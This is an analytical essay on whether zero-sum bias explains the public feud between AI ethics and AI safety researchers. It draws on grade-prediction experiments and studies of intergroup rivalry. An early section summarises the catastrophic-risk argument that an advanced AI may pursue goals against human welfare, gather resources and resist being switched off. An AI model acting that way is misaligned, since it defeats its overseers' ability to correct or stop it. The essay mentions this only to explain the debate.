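# Zero-sum thinking and the conflict between researchers on present AI harms and on catastrophic AI risk

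## The two research communities and the explanation to be tested

Two main communities research the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI). Present-harm researchers, commonly called the AI ethics community, study harms that AI systems already cause, such as biased decisions, surveillance and labour abuses. Catastrophic-risk researchers, commonly called the AI safety community, study how more advanced AI could cause mass death, loss of human control or human extinction. Both want AI to turn out well for society, but since about 2016 they have quarrelled in public over which dangers deserve money, press coverage and government attention.

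One possible psychological explanation of the quarrel is zero-sum bias, the tendency to judge that one party's gain must be another's loss when both could gain. A researcher with this bias would see every grant or headline that goes to the other community as a loss for their own.

### What each community studies

Present-harm researchers typically study systems already in use in courtrooms, hospitals or banks. Crawford and Calo (2016) gave several examples in Nature. Reporters at ProPublica had found that software for predicting reoffending was almost twice as likely to flag black defendants by mistake as white ones. A machine-learning model for pneumonia classed patients with asthma as safe to send home, although asthma puts them at high risk. The hospital had always moved such patients straight to intensive care, so they rarely appeared in the model's training records as needing further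 care. Explaining such errors requires knowledge of hospital rules and insurance policies as well as code, so the field draws on law, sociology and anthropology. Its best-known conference, FAccT (Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency), grew out of workshops that Crawford and Calo praised in 2016.

Catastrophic-risk researchers work mostly on systems that do not exist yet. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, Clark and Whittlestone, 2023) defines their subject as preventing AI from posing risks at least comparable in moral weight to human extinction. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who has taught AI ethics but places most of his own work on the safety side, sets out the basic case in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024). He argues that people can probably build machines far better than humans at whatever it takes to gain power,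 and may do so soon. Unless the builders take great care, such a machine may end up with goals that conflict with human welfare, and almost any goal would give it a reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off. The unsolved problem of giving AI systems the goals people want them to have is called "alignment". For these claims, Häggström cites works including Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), preprints, company reports and posts on the websites LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, a much less conventional literature than most academic fields have.

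### Why "near-term" and "long-term" are poor labels

Many writers tell the communities apart by time, calling bias and surveillance "near-term" problems and catastrophe a "long-term" one. Häggström wants to drop the terms. In 2020 the most ambitious forecast of transformative AI, by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, had a median about three decades away. By mid-2024 many forecasts put it less than ten years away, and the shortest tended to come from people in or near the leading AI companies. Someone who expects humans to lose control of AI this decade does not think of the problem as long-term.

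"Near-term" has the opposite defect, since algorithmic discrimination will not go away soon. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, add that the word can imply short-sightedness, while "long-term" can sound like self-congratulation. They dislike "ethics" and "safety" almost as much. Concern for future generations is also an ethical position, and being stopped by the police because of a biased system is also a safety problem.

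The two communities also interact. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, asked for a clearer account of research priorities than those two labels allow. They presented the paper at a conference on AI, ethics and society that takes papers on both near- and long-term issues. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, called it a mistake to see the two sets of issues as disconnected. Members of the same community also quarrel. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, has complained of a growing split among safety researchers. In a passage reproduced in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in*, he describes one camp as willing to race to superintelligence as long as the race is "safe".

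### The dispute from 2016 to 2023

Crawford and Calo opened their October 2016 article with an early version of the distraction argument, the claim that talk of AI catastrophe draws attention and resources away from present harms. However, they counted thought experiments about superintelligent machines among the valuable but insufficient ways of thinking about AI. They urged funders to invest much more in studying AI's social effects, without asking them to take the money from anyone else.

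Crawford was blunter in The New York Times the same year, complaining that warnings about superintelligence had "attracted millions of dollars and spawned a multitude of conferences". Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, took that passage as representative of "presentists", a faction that wants attention to go to existing and near-term AI. He contrasted them with "futurists", who want it to go to radically transformative AI. Baum's presentists are a wider group than present-harm researchers and include most ordinary AI engineers, among them Andrew Ng, who likened worry about future AI to worry about overpopulation on Mars. Ng's stated reason was that the future is too uncertain to plan for, so people can evidently dismiss catastrophic risk without feeling any rivalry over grants.

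The next criticism was more hostile and went well beyond saying that the other side got too much attention. On 30 November 2022, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru attacked effective altruism in the Wired article *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’*. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and it has funded and staffed much catastrophic-risk research. Gebru wrote that the movement was driving the AI research agenda and, in the name of safety, creating a race to spread harmful systems.

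In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed. The letter cited "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models by Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who promptly disowned the letter. They agreed with some of its recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but said these were "overshadowed by fearmongering and AI hype", in a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. According to the summary on the website of Gebru's institute, DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, they asked regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative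 labour practices. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell also complained that the letter's priorities benefited the Future of Life Institute's supporters, and called ignoring present harms "a privilege that some of us don't have".

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in spring 2023 and began to warn of the dangers of advanced AI. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, replied that people should recognise science fiction "dressed up as science" and turn to the problems of today. In June, the Nature editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* compared talk of extinction to a magician's sleight of hand and said that debates about present harms were "being starved of oxygen". It also argued that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages nations to race to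 build one, and that the discussion had let a homogeneous group of executives and technologists decide who counts as an expert.

Price and Connelly (2023), each a current or former head of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, answered within weeks in *Nature and the Machines*. They called it absurd to assume that people cannot worry about two things at once, which is close to accusing the editors of zero-sum bias. Their reply dismisses the complaint about attention too quickly, because even if people can hold two worries, a front page has only one lead story and a summit has limited time.

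Catastrophic-risk researchers have also been dismissive, partly because of their ethics. Baum describes a view on which the vast number of possible future lives makes "merely near-term" problems trivial, including racial bias in sentencing. On that view, the serious competitors for attention are nuclear war and global warming rather than AI bias. Hinton has said that the replacement of humans as the "apex intelligence" is a more serious threat than bias and discrimination, while adding that those need urgent action. Bristow and colleagues record that others have been ruder, writing off present-harm researchers' concerns as arguments about status or as politically one-sided "pet issues", and that some have gloated over their own press coverage.

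Häggström expected the two communities to accuse each other equally of stealing attention, but found that calls for the other side to step back came overwhelmingly from AI ethicists rather than catastrophic-risk researchers. This is one partisan's impression from reading and conversation. If it is accurate, it might simply be because people who think they are getting more of the coverage have little reason to ask for that.

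### Piper's suggestion about scarcity

In August 2022, before the worst of the conflict, the Vox journalist Kelsey Piper proposed an explanation in *There are two factions working to prevent AI dangers*. Piper (2022) pointed out that the two communities often work on similar problems and compared them with climate scientists. Those who study the present effects of warming do not usually condemn those who study its long-term effects, and modellers of the worst cases do not tell people working on heatwaves that they are wasting their time. Piper guessed that the public gave AI very little attention, and that when attention and resources feel scarce, people feel threatened by other people's projects because any interest those projects attract seems to be taken from their own.

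This is plausible, but the feud got worse even as public attention to AI rose enormously after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Perhaps researchers still felt that attention was scarce when it no longer was, or perhaps something else was driving the feud.

Piper's suggestion also leaves open whether the researchers are mistaken. If attention really is scarce, they are right to feel threatened and there is no bias to explain. Zero-sum bias, which the psychologist Daniel Meegan studied through students' predictions of one another's grades, is the error of treating a resource as fixed when it isn't.

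### Share times total

In a zero-sum situation, or fixed pie, any gain for one party is an equal loss for the others. Häggström explains the alternative with two neighbouring fields, A and B, inside a larger field C, which here would be all work on the effects of AI on society. If the pool of attention for C is fixed, more for A means less for B. But attention to A might convince people that C as a whole matters. The pool then grows, and if enough of the new attention goes to B, B ends up with more than it had. Economists call A and B substitutes if support for one reduces support for the other, and complements if support for one increases it.

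A little arithmetic separates a real loss from an apparent one. The amount a community receives is its share multiplied by the total:

amount = share × total

When the total grows, a community loses only if its share shrinks by a larger factor. For example, if newspapers printed 100 articles on AI risk one year and 200 the next, a community would get fewer articles only if its share fell by more than half.

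| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| All articles on AI risk | 100 | 200 |
| Share on present harms | 60% | 35% |
| Articles on present harms | 60 | 70 |
| Articles on catastrophic risk | 40 | 130 |

Present-harm researchers' share of the coverage has fallen from a clear majority to about a third, but their article count has risen from 60 to 70. A 30% share would have kept the count at 60, and a 25% share would have reduced it to 50.

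The example also suggests how an intelligent person could come to believe in a fixed pie. Shares always add up to 100%, so anyone who follows them will see one side's gain equal the other's loss, whatever happens to the total. Sometimes the share is what matters. If a minister will act on only one worry about AI, ranking second doesn't help, even if the minister is considering more worries than before.

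Passing the test does not settle the question of cause. Suppose that without the surge of interest in catastrophe, newspapers would have printed 150 articles in the second year, 90 of them on present harms. The actual 70 articles on present harms would then be ten more than the year before, but 20 fewer than there would have been without the surge. Before-and-after figures can refute the claim that a community lost what it had, but finding out whether the other community held it back requires an experiment or a good estimate of what would have happened otherwise.

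### The four claims inside the explanation

The statement "they fight because they think the pie is fixed" contains several claims, and they can fail separately.

1. Researchers perceive a fixed pie.
2. The pie is not fixed.
3. That perception drives the attacks.
4. The attacks bring the attacker no gain.

Zero-sum bias explains the conflict only if the first three are true. The crab-bucket pattern applies to AI researchers only if the fourth is true as well. In this pattern, named after crabs pulling each other back into a bucket, people hold back a peer who is getting ahead even though they gain nothing by it.

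The Nature editors' line about oxygen is decent evidence that the first claim is true, at least of the editors themselves. Whether the second claim is true may depend on the resource, such as grants, newspaper space or time with a minister, so it needs checking for each one.

The third claim looks the most doubtful, given the statements above. If money and coverage were unlimited, the complaint about oxygen would disappear, but Gebru's would remain, because someone who believes that a movement is speeding up the spread of harmful systems has reason to oppose it at any level of funding. Mitchell's complaint about whose interests the pause letter served would also remain.

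The conflict may even cause the zero-sum thinking, rather than result from it. Bristow and colleagues treat the probability of uncontrollable AI as one of the root disagreements, and they list how far resources are zero-sum among the disputes it contributes to. Researchers who think a risk is imaginary will see money spent on it as wasted, and will naturally imagine that money going to their own field instead.

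The fourth claim is in some tension with the first. A researcher who believes in a fixed pie expects to gain by attacking, since whatever the rival loses must go somewhere. The comparison to a crab fits only if that expectation is wrong. If a hostile article does move a grant, an invitation or press coverage from the rival community to the attacker's, the attacker has gained and is engaged in competition.

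## The grade-prediction experiments and what they show

In *Zero-sum bias*, Meegan (2010) introduced the term and tested the idea in three experiments with students at the University of Guelph in Canada. Grades suit this test because the same letter can be scarce or unlimited, depending on the marking rules. An instructor who grades on a curve ranks students against one another and gives out a set number of As, so one student's A leaves one fewer for the others. Guelph forbids this and requires instructors to compare each piece of work with a fixed standard, so if the whole class does excellent work, the whole class should get As.

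Most of the students had little experience of grading on a curve, which their primary and secondary schools hadn't allowed either. Even so, Meegan had noticed that they often talked as if the number of good grades were limited.

### Predicting the twentieth grade

Participants read a short scenario about a Guelph course in which 20 students each give one graded presentation. A bar chart showed the grades of the first 19. Participants then picked the most likely grade for the 20th presenter from A, B, C, D and F, knowing nothing about that student.

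For Experiment 1, Meegan randomly divided 556 students into two groups of 278. One group saw a chart with mostly high grades, and the other saw a symmetrical chart with as many low grades as high ones. Students who keep the marking rules in mind should take a lot of high grades as a sign of an easy task or a generous marker, and expect the next presenter to do well too. Those who think of high grades as limited should expect the next presenter to do badly, because most of the high grades would already be gone.

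Meegan reports how many people chose each grade in total, along with a chi-squared statistic, a measure of how unevenly those people fell into the two groups. The separate counts for each group appear only as bars on a chart. Because the groups were the same size, a little algebra recovers the counts:

chi-squared = (difference between the two groups)² ÷ (total for both groups)

For example, 55 people predicted a D, and the chi-squared value was 30.56. The difference between the groups was therefore the square root of 55 × 30.56, or 41, which means the split was 48 to 7. The table applies the same calculation to every grade in all three experiments. These counts are unpublished, but each row adds up to the correct number of participants, so they are very probably right.

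| Grades already given | A | B | C | D | F | D or F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, symmetrical | 54 | 147 | 65 | 7 | 5 | 4% |
| Experiment 1, mostly high | 32 | 107 | 73 | 48 | 18 | 24% |
| Experiment 2, symmetrical | 33 | 75 | 40 | 4 | 2 | 4% |
| Experiment 2, mostly low | 23 | 61 | 47 | 16 | 7 | 15% |
| Experiment 3, mostly high, no reminder | 19 | 68 | 56 | 27 | 14 | 22% |
| Experiment 3, mostly high, with reminder | 30 | 79 | 61 | 12 | 2 | 8% |

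In Experiment 1, 66 students predicted a D or an F after seeing mostly high grades, compared with 12 after the symmetrical chart. Predictions of an A or a B fell from 72% to 50%.

That is a big effect for a change to one bar chart, but half the students still predicted an A or a B after seeing all those high grades, and B was the most popular answer in both groups. At least 62 of the 278 answers, a little over a fifth, would have had to change to produce the difference. Meegan concludes that "people are prone to perceive a competition for limited resources", which is a fair description of a sizeable minority of these students. Some of the others may have had a weaker form of the same intuition, since a student who became less confident of a B but still thought it the most likely grade would have given the same answer.

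### The bias ran one way

Experiment 2 tested the reverse case. Of 308 students, half saw the symmetrical chart and half saw a chart with mostly low grades. Those who saw mostly low grades were less likely to predict an A or a B (55% versus 70%) and more likely to predict a D or an F (15% versus 4%). If they had assumed a fixed supply of high grades, they should have expected plenty to remain. They seem instead to have drawn the sensible conclusion that the task was hard or the marker strict. The two groups' predictions differed significantly overall, but among the individual grades only the increase in Ds was significant.

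Meegan infers that people apply a zero-sum rule of thumb only when others receive something desirable. For most of human history food, mates and high rank were scarce, so someone else's gain, unlike their bad luck, was a warning that supplies were running low. Meegan suggests that the rule may have evolved to help people compete inside small groups, but admits that the three experiments are not enough to show this. The students might instead have learned it by growing up in a culture where classmates compete for a limited number of good careers.

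The results of Experiment 2 also make it hard to say exactly what the students believed. Nineteen of the 20 presentations were over, so anyone who believed in a quota of high grades, and saw most of it unused, should have expected the last presenter to get one. On balance, the students' predictions moved the other way. They apparently felt that other people's high grades made one less likely for the last presenter, but not that other people's low grades made one more likely. This fits poorly with the later summary in *Risky prospects and risk aversion tendencies* (Burleigh and Meegan, 2017), which describes the 2010 finding as a bias towards assuming that the course used a curve.

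If researchers in the two AI communities have the same lopsided intuition, a large grant to the other community will alarm them, but they won't necessarily expect to benefit when the other community loses one. This kind of zero-sum bias would explain resentment better than it would explain an attack meant to win the money back.

### What a reminder of the rules changed

All 368 students in Experiment 3 saw the chart with mostly high grades. Half of them also read a paragraph quoting Guelph's ban on predetermined grade distributions and explaining that students were not competing for a limited number of As and Bs. Predictions of a D or an F were much rarer in this half: 14 out of 184, compared with 41 out of 184 among students who had not read the paragraph. (These counts are also derived.)

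The students without the reminder were in the same position as the students in Experiment 1 who saw mostly high grades, and a similar share of them predicted a D or an F (22%, compared with 24% in Experiment 1). The results for the two groups who saw symmetrical charts were just as close. Meegan's basic effect therefore appeared in two separate samples from the same university.

The reminder had less effect on predictions of high grades. Predictions of an A or a B rose from 47% to 59%, but the increase was not statistically significant for either grade. Students who fully understood that high grades were unlimited should have been more optimistic after a chart of mostly high grades than after a symmetrical one. But even the reminded students were less optimistic than students in the other two experiments, where 70% or more predicted an A or a B after a symmetrical chart. The comparison is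 rough because it crosses experiments, but it suggests that the reminder stopped many students from expecting a very low grade without convincing them that earlier high grades were a good sign for the next presenter.

Some participants may also have just given the answer they thought the experimenter wanted. The paragraph immediately before the question made it nearly obvious which answer the experimenter considered mistaken. Whether such reminders could calm a real conflict is a separate question.

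### Other reasons to predict a bad grade

The most familiar alternative explanation is the gambler's fallacy, the belief that after a run of one result the opposite is due. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue found in *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy* that asylum judges, loan officers and baseball umpires tended to make the opposite decision to the one before, and they thought this fallacy was the most likely reason. Meegan's students could likewise have felt that a bad presentation was due after so many good ones.

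However, a student who thinks like that should also feel that a good presentation is due after many bad ones, and Experiment 2 found no sign of this. The effect of the reminder is also hard to explain this way. Telling students that there was no quota of As removed about two-thirds of the Ds and Fs, but telling gamblers that the casino has no quota of reds wouldn't stop them believing that red is due. A one-sided version of the fallacy could fit the results of Experiment 2, if students believe that good runs have to end and bad runs don't, but it would be very hard to distinguish from the rule of thumb that Meegan proposes.

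Meegan also raises the possibility that the students were drawing on experience. Guelph allows nearly everyone in a class to get a very high grade, but this rarely happens because the quality of students' work usually varies around a middling average. That justifies doubting, before a course begins, that all 20 presenters will do brilliantly, but not predicting a D for the last presenter once the other 19 have mostly done well. A fair coin is extremely unlikely to land heads 20 times in a row, but after 19 heads the chance of another is still a half. With grades, the chance of another good one should be higher than usual, since the first 19 are evidence of an easy task or a lenient marker. Students might also suspect that weak presenters put off their turn until the end, but that would have lowered predictions in both groups, so it can't explain the difference between them.

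A more interesting defence of the students is that markers, like some other evaluators, may become harsher after a series of strong performances, whatever the official rules. Radbruch and Schiprowski (2024), in *Interview Sequences and the Formation of Subjective Assessments*, studied about 29,000 interviews for a prestigious German study grant and about 8,000 at a consulting company. The interviewers had no explicit quota, and the organisers assigned candidates to time slots roughly at random. A candidate who came straight after someone with a "yes" was about 15% less likely to get a "yes" in the grant interviews, and about 40% less likely at the company. Radbruch and Schiprowski think interviewers compared each candidate with the one they remembered best, so a decent candidate looked weaker after an excellent one.

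Simonsohn and Gino (2013), in *Daily Horizons*, found something similar in more than 9,000 interviews for an American business school. The higher an interviewer's average score so far that day, the lower the next applicant's score tended to be. Simonsohn and Gino suggest that interviewers want each day's scores to resemble the overall pattern, perhaps because they feel a weaker candidate is due. Gino supplied the data. After doubts arose about data in other papers by Gino, Simonsohn rechecked the files. Simonsohn reported no sign of tampering, but described the check as partial, in a September 2023 note on Many Co-Authors (2023), a website where Gino's collaborators account for their data.

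A student who had noticed this habit would have some reason to be pessimistic, but not much. In the business-school interviews, a rise of 0.75 points in the day's average lowered the next score by about 0.075 points on a five-point scale. Markers who behaved like that might occasionally give a C instead of a B, but they wouldn't make a D or an F nearly six times as common, which is how much more often students predicted one in Experiment 1.

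Job interviews are also a poor match for the classroom. *Hungry Professors?* (Bergonzoli, Bieri and colleagues, 2024) used a closer match, more than 14,000 oral exams at the University of Lausanne's law school, where the order of the students was effectively random. When the previous three students had averaged one point higher on the Swiss scale of 1 to 6, the next student's grade was 0.46 points higher. After controls for the exam, student, professor and date, the difference shrank to 0.05 points.

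For judging Meegan's students, the raw figure is more useful than the controlled one, because the controls remove the effects of a lenient professor or an easy exam, which an observer should suspect on seeing a run of high grades. And if the Lausanne professors had been balancing good grades with bad ones, the controlled figure should have been negative. So where someone has checked real exam grades, the results fit well with Meegan's assumption that the correct prediction after high grades is another fairly high one.

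### Grades lose value when everyone has them

Schubert makes a different objection in *Positive sum-bias*, an essay about the mistake of overlooking real losses to other people. Employers and graduate schools have limited places and use grades to choose between applicants. Giving one student a higher grade therefore very slightly lowers every other student's chances, even though it seems to hurt nobody. Schubert estimates that these tiny harms add up to about as much as the favoured student gains. High grades are a positional good, meaning that they are worth less to each holder as more people have them.

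Schubert is right that Meegan's phrase "unlimited resource" is too simple. Guelph can give any number of As, but it can't give every student an advantage over the others. A student who resents a classmate's A may be right that it makes the classmate a stronger competitor for jobs.

This doesn't justify the predictions in the experiments, though, because Meegan asked which grade the next presenter would receive, not what the grade would be worth to an employer. If 15 classmates have As, a 16th A may be less impressive, but it is no harder to get. The students who predicted a D may have taken a true belief about careers and applied it to marking, where it is false. Meegan similarly suggests that students learn to treat everything connected with their careers as scarce.

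AI researchers could make the same mistake, or be unfairly accused of it. A researcher who says "their success is our loss" might be wrong if they mean money but right if they mean influence.

### How wording changes the answer

Meegan inferred zero-sum thinking from predictions. A survey could simply ask people whether they agree that one side's gain is the other's loss, but Smithson and Shou (2016), in *Asymmetries in Responses to Attitude Statements*, showed that the answer depends heavily on how the sentence runs. Any claim about a fixed pie has four versions:

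- The more A gets, the less B gets.
- The less A gets, the more B gets.
- The more B gets, the less A gets.
- The less B gets, the more A gets.

If the total is fixed, all four statements are true, and someone who believes it is fixed should agree with them equally. In three studies, Smithson and Shou asked adults in the United States, Britain, India and China to rate their agreement with statements of this kind, and people seldom agreed with the four versions equally. For instance, participants agreed much more strongly that when the rich get richer, the poor get poorer than that when the rich get poorer, the poor get richer. In the American sample of the second study, the odds of a higher agreement rating were about six times as great for the first wording. Agreement differed across the four versions even for hours of cloud and sunshine, where more of one must mean less of the other.

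One-way thinking is reasonable for most real resources. If your best friend starts giving more attention to somebody else, that attention is no longer available to you. If your friend later loses interest in that person, the spare attention might come to you, but it might equally go to a third friend or a new hobby. Smithson and Shou connect this intuition with Meegan's one-way result. Similarly, a newspaper that drops a story about human extinction may fill the space with football. But this reasoning doesn't apply to Experiment 2, because only one presenter was left, so an unused high grade could only go to that presenter.

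A single survey question can't measure how zero-sum somebody's thinking is. Present-harm researchers might well agree that the more attention catastrophic risk gets, the less bias and surveillance get, yet doubt that less attention to catastrophic risk would mean more for their own issues. A pollster would find a firm zero-sum belief by asking only about the first claim, but might find hardly any by asking only about the second. Smithson and Shou also suggest, though they didn't test it, that hearing "the more they get, the less we get" may make a group feel more rivalry than hearing the same claim the other way round. If they are right, the Nature editors' line about oxygen is the kind of wording most likely to make readers feel robbed.

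### From a stranger's grade to a rival's grant

Nobody seems to have published an independent replication of Meegan's three experiments. The 1,232 participants were a large enough sample, but they all attended one university and answered a question about one imaginary course.

That question is far removed from a feud between researchers. The students were predicting a stranger's grade. They had nothing to gain or lose from the 20th presentation, weren't competing with the presenter, and couldn't help or harm anybody. They didn't belong to rival groups either. Meegan thinks the same rule of thumb might make people resist immigration, foreign trade and high executive pay, but he offers this as an extension of the idea, and the evolutionary explanation behind it concerns competition within a group. The grade predictions also can't show whether people who expect scarcity go on to pull others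 down, like the crabs in the bucket.

Burleigh and Meegan's 2017 paper moves from predictions to what people say they would do. They asked 234 American adults online to imagine being a student who needs 90% on the next exam for a scholarship. A classmate who missed an important lecture wants to borrow the student's notes. When the instructor graded on a curve, participants rated their willingness to share at an average of 3.8 out of 7 if the classmate ranked one place ahead, and 5.1 if the classmate ranked far behind and posed little threat. Without a curve, the average for the classmate one place ahead was 6.2, and the classmate's standing made no significant difference. A second study with 180 people found the same pattern.

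These participants were selfish only where sharing could harm them. They knew from the instructions whether the course was a competition and responded accordingly, which is consistent with the effect of the reminder in Experiment 3. If AI researchers are similar, those who know that a funder has enough for both communities should feel little rivalry over its grants, but researchers seldom know this. In one version of Burleigh and Meegan's second study, the course had a curve but the classmate's rank was unknown. Answers clustered at the two ends of the scale, with some people treating the classmate as a threat and others happy to help. These situations were imaginary, however, and refusing to lend notes is very different from campaigning against somebody's field.

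### When a zero-sum judgment is correct

Near the end of the 2010 paper, Meegan warns that publicising zero-sum bias could lead people to dismiss accurate zero-sum judgments. In Meegan's example, economists often attribute opposition to free trade agreements to zero-sum intuitions. Trade commonly benefits both sides, but some agreements have made one side worse off. Meegan therefore thinks supporters of a new agreement should argue that it in particular is likely to benefit both parties, rather than rely on the general record of trade.

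Schubert goes further and doubts that people generally lean towards zero-sum thinking. When donors give to one cause, for example, they tend to forget that they can't give the same money to another. Schubert suspects that writers discuss zero-sum bias more than the opposite bias because people like to hear that everyone's interests are compatible.

The warning applies to Price and Connelly's reply to Nature. Meegan could call the students' predictions biased because Guelph has a written rule against quotas. No such rule covers foundations, newspapers or ministers, so anyone calling a complaining researcher biased would first have to check whether the budget is fixed.

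## From expecting scarcity to pulling others down

The crab-bucket image comes from a story about fishing. A bucket of live crabs supposedly needs no lid, because whenever one crab starts to climb out, the others pull it back, and they all get eaten. Writers usually use the story to describe people who resent a peer for doing well, an attitude often summarized as "if I can't have it, neither can you". They have applied it to hospital staff, deaf communities and the politics of health-care reform in California.

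The evidence about crabs is anecdotal, and it wouldn't show a motive anyway, since a crab that grabs a climbing neighbour may just be trying to get out itself. Motive matters a great deal in people. A company that undercuts a rival holds it back but also wins customers, which is strategic competition, whereas people in the crab-bucket pattern gain nothing by pulling others down.

Meegan's grade experiments gave students no chance to pull anybody down, though popular accounts of the pattern cite them in support. Effectiviology's *The Zero-Sum Bias*, a popular guide, similarly lists selfish and discriminatory behaviour among the effects of the bias. A researcher who expects scarcity will attack a rival only if they think the rival's gains come out of their own share, mind this enough to want the rival to have less, and then choose to attack rather than work harder or walk away. To behave like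 the crabs, they must also do it for no gain.

### An invented example

The table below uses invented figures. Group B has had a good year, and group A is deciding how to respond. The points stand for whatever the groups care about, such as grants or press coverage.

| A's choice | A gets | B gets | Total | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave B alone | 10 | 14 | 24 | −4 |
| Outbid B for a grant | 12 | 11 | 23 | +1 |
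| Attack B in public | 10 | 8 | 18 | +2 |
| Attack B harder, at some cost | 8 | 3 | 11 | +5 |

A should outbid B if it wants as many points as possible for itself, and leave B alone if it wants the highest total for both groups. The hardest attack leaves A with fewer points than doing nothing, so A would choose it only if it cared about its lead over B. The ordinary public attack is the pure crab-bucket case, because B loses six points and A gains none.

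But if A believes that the total is fixed at 24, it will expect to gain the six points that B loses. That would give it 16, which is more than it could get by outbidding B. A selfish group with this belief would attack because of its mistake, and an observer who saw only the attack couldn't tell it from a group that wanted B to suffer. Once A learned the real figures, it should stop if it was only mistaken, but it would have no reason to stop if it wanted to be ahead.

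Zero-sum bias can explain the mistaken competitor. Explaining the other group requires a different motive.

### "They are gaining at our expense"

People can believe that something is scarce without feeling that anyone in particular is taking it from them. Roberts and Davidai (2022), in *The psychology of asymmetric zero-sum beliefs*, examined that feeling in seven studies covering international relations, negotiation, party politics and rank at work. Participants were more inclined to believe that others succeeded at their expense than the reverse. Americans, for instance, tended to think that the United States loses when China gains, but that the whole world, including China, gains when the United States does. Democrats and Republicans each thought that the other party's success benefited only its own voters, but that their own party's success benefited everyone.

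The asymmetry appeared when participants were on one of the two sides, but not when they judged how two other parties affected each other, so it can't come from a general rule of thumb about how resources work. Roberts and Davidai attribute it to threat. The more threatened participants felt by another country, party or colleague, the more they saw its gains as their losses, but threat didn't affect how they saw their own gains. Both correlational and experimental evidence showed this pattern. Reassuring participants about their own side's strengths removed the asymmetry. In an example from *The psychology of zero-sum beliefs*, a review by Davidai and Tepper (2023), telling Americans about their country's advantages over China made them less inclined to see relations between the two countries as zero-sum.

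If AI researchers think like this, each community could believe that the other is taking its share while sincerely regarding its own work as good for everyone. A catastrophic-risk researcher might argue that better control of AI systems would also help reduce bias, and a present-harm researcher might reply that regulating current systems makes future ones safer, without either feeling like a competitor. However, Roberts and Davidai's results concern what people believe about their rivals, and someone who feels reassured may not treat a rival any better.

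People also overestimate how zero-sum other people's thinking is. *Second-Order Zero-Sum Misbeliefs* (2025) reports this consistently across 12 studies with 2,615 participants, apparently because people pictured others as purely self-interested. So a researcher might expect the other community to fight over a budget, and get ready to fight back, even if nobody on either side thinks the budget is fixed.

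### Why a peer's success can hurt

The social psychologist Abraham Tesser proposed a reason people might resent another person's success even when nothing is scarce. In his theory of self-evaluation maintenance, people judge themselves partly by comparison with those close to them, and a close person's success threatens their self-regard if it comes in a field they care about. A novelist may be delighted by a sister's Olympic medal but find it much harder to take if the sister wins a literary prize. The novelist can protect their self-regard by seeing less of the sister, deciding that prizes don't matter, or trying to spoil her success.

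In 1980, Tesser and Smith looked for the last of these reactions with a word-guessing game in which participants chose how helpful to make their clues. Participants tended to give easier clues to friends than to strangers when they thought the game was trivial, but harder ones when they thought it measured important abilities.

In the crab-bucket pattern, people hold somebody back for no gain. But people who feel better after holding a colleague back have gained something. If that feeling counts, almost every deliberate act brings a gain, and the pattern can hardly exist. The idea is only useful if "gain" means more of what the two sides are supposedly competing for, such as money, coverage and influence.

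Relative deprivation is the feeling of having unfairly little compared with other people, and it can get worse while a person's own situation improves. The sociologist Samuel Stouffer found that American soldiers in units with many promotions were less satisfied than soldiers in units with few, even though their chances of promotion were better. Those who missed out saw more of their comrades promoted. Similarly, in the invented newspaper figures from the first section, coverage of present harms grew in the second year, but coverage of catastrophic risk more than tripled. A present-harm researcher could easily experience that year as a bad one.

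Such comparisons can also produce zero-sum beliefs. Davidai and Tepper describe experiments in which prompting people to compare themselves with the financially successful made them see success as more zero-sum. Chun, Sherf and Slepian (2023) found that feedback comparing employees with their co-workers could strengthen zero-sum beliefs even in people who had done well, and they propose that it leads people to treat a colleague's achievement as a standard to beat. Journalists who ask which of two camps is right about AI invite much the same comparison.

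If resentment can come first and the belief in a fixed pie second, correcting the belief might leave the resentment in place.

### Giving up points to stay ahead

Tesser's theory is about individuals, whereas the AI dispute is partly between groups. Henri Tajfel described the best-known experiments on favouring one's own group in *Experiments in Intergroup Discrimination* (Scientific American, 1970). He wanted to know whether people need a history of conflict before they discriminate, so he tried to create groups with no history.

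In the first experiment, which Psychology Rocks' *Tajfel et al (1970)* summarises, 64 British schoolboys aged 14 and 15 estimated the number of dots on a screen. The researchers told each boy he was an "overestimator" or an "underestimator", but assigned the labels at random. The boys then used grids of paired numbers to award points worth money to other boys. They could reward members of either group but never themselves, as Open Textbooks for Hong Kong explains.

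A second experiment used grids designed to separate the boys' motives. In one grid, the options ran from 7 points for a boy in the chooser's own group and 1 for a boy in the other group, through 13 each, to 19 and 25. The last option gave the most points both to the chooser's own group and to the two groups combined. Choosing 7 and 1 instead gave the chooser's own group 12 fewer points, but put it six points ahead rather than six behind. Age of the Sage's *Henri Tajfel, experiments* reports that the boys cared more about making the gap as large as possible than about getting more for everyone.

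This is closer to crab-bucket behaviour than anything in Meegan's experiments. The boys chose smaller rewards for other people in order to stay ahead of them, even though the choice could not earn the boys any money. Zero-sum bias can't be the reason, because the grid showed that the total varied from 8 points at one end to 44 at the other. People can evidently hold others back without mistakenly believing that resources are scarce.

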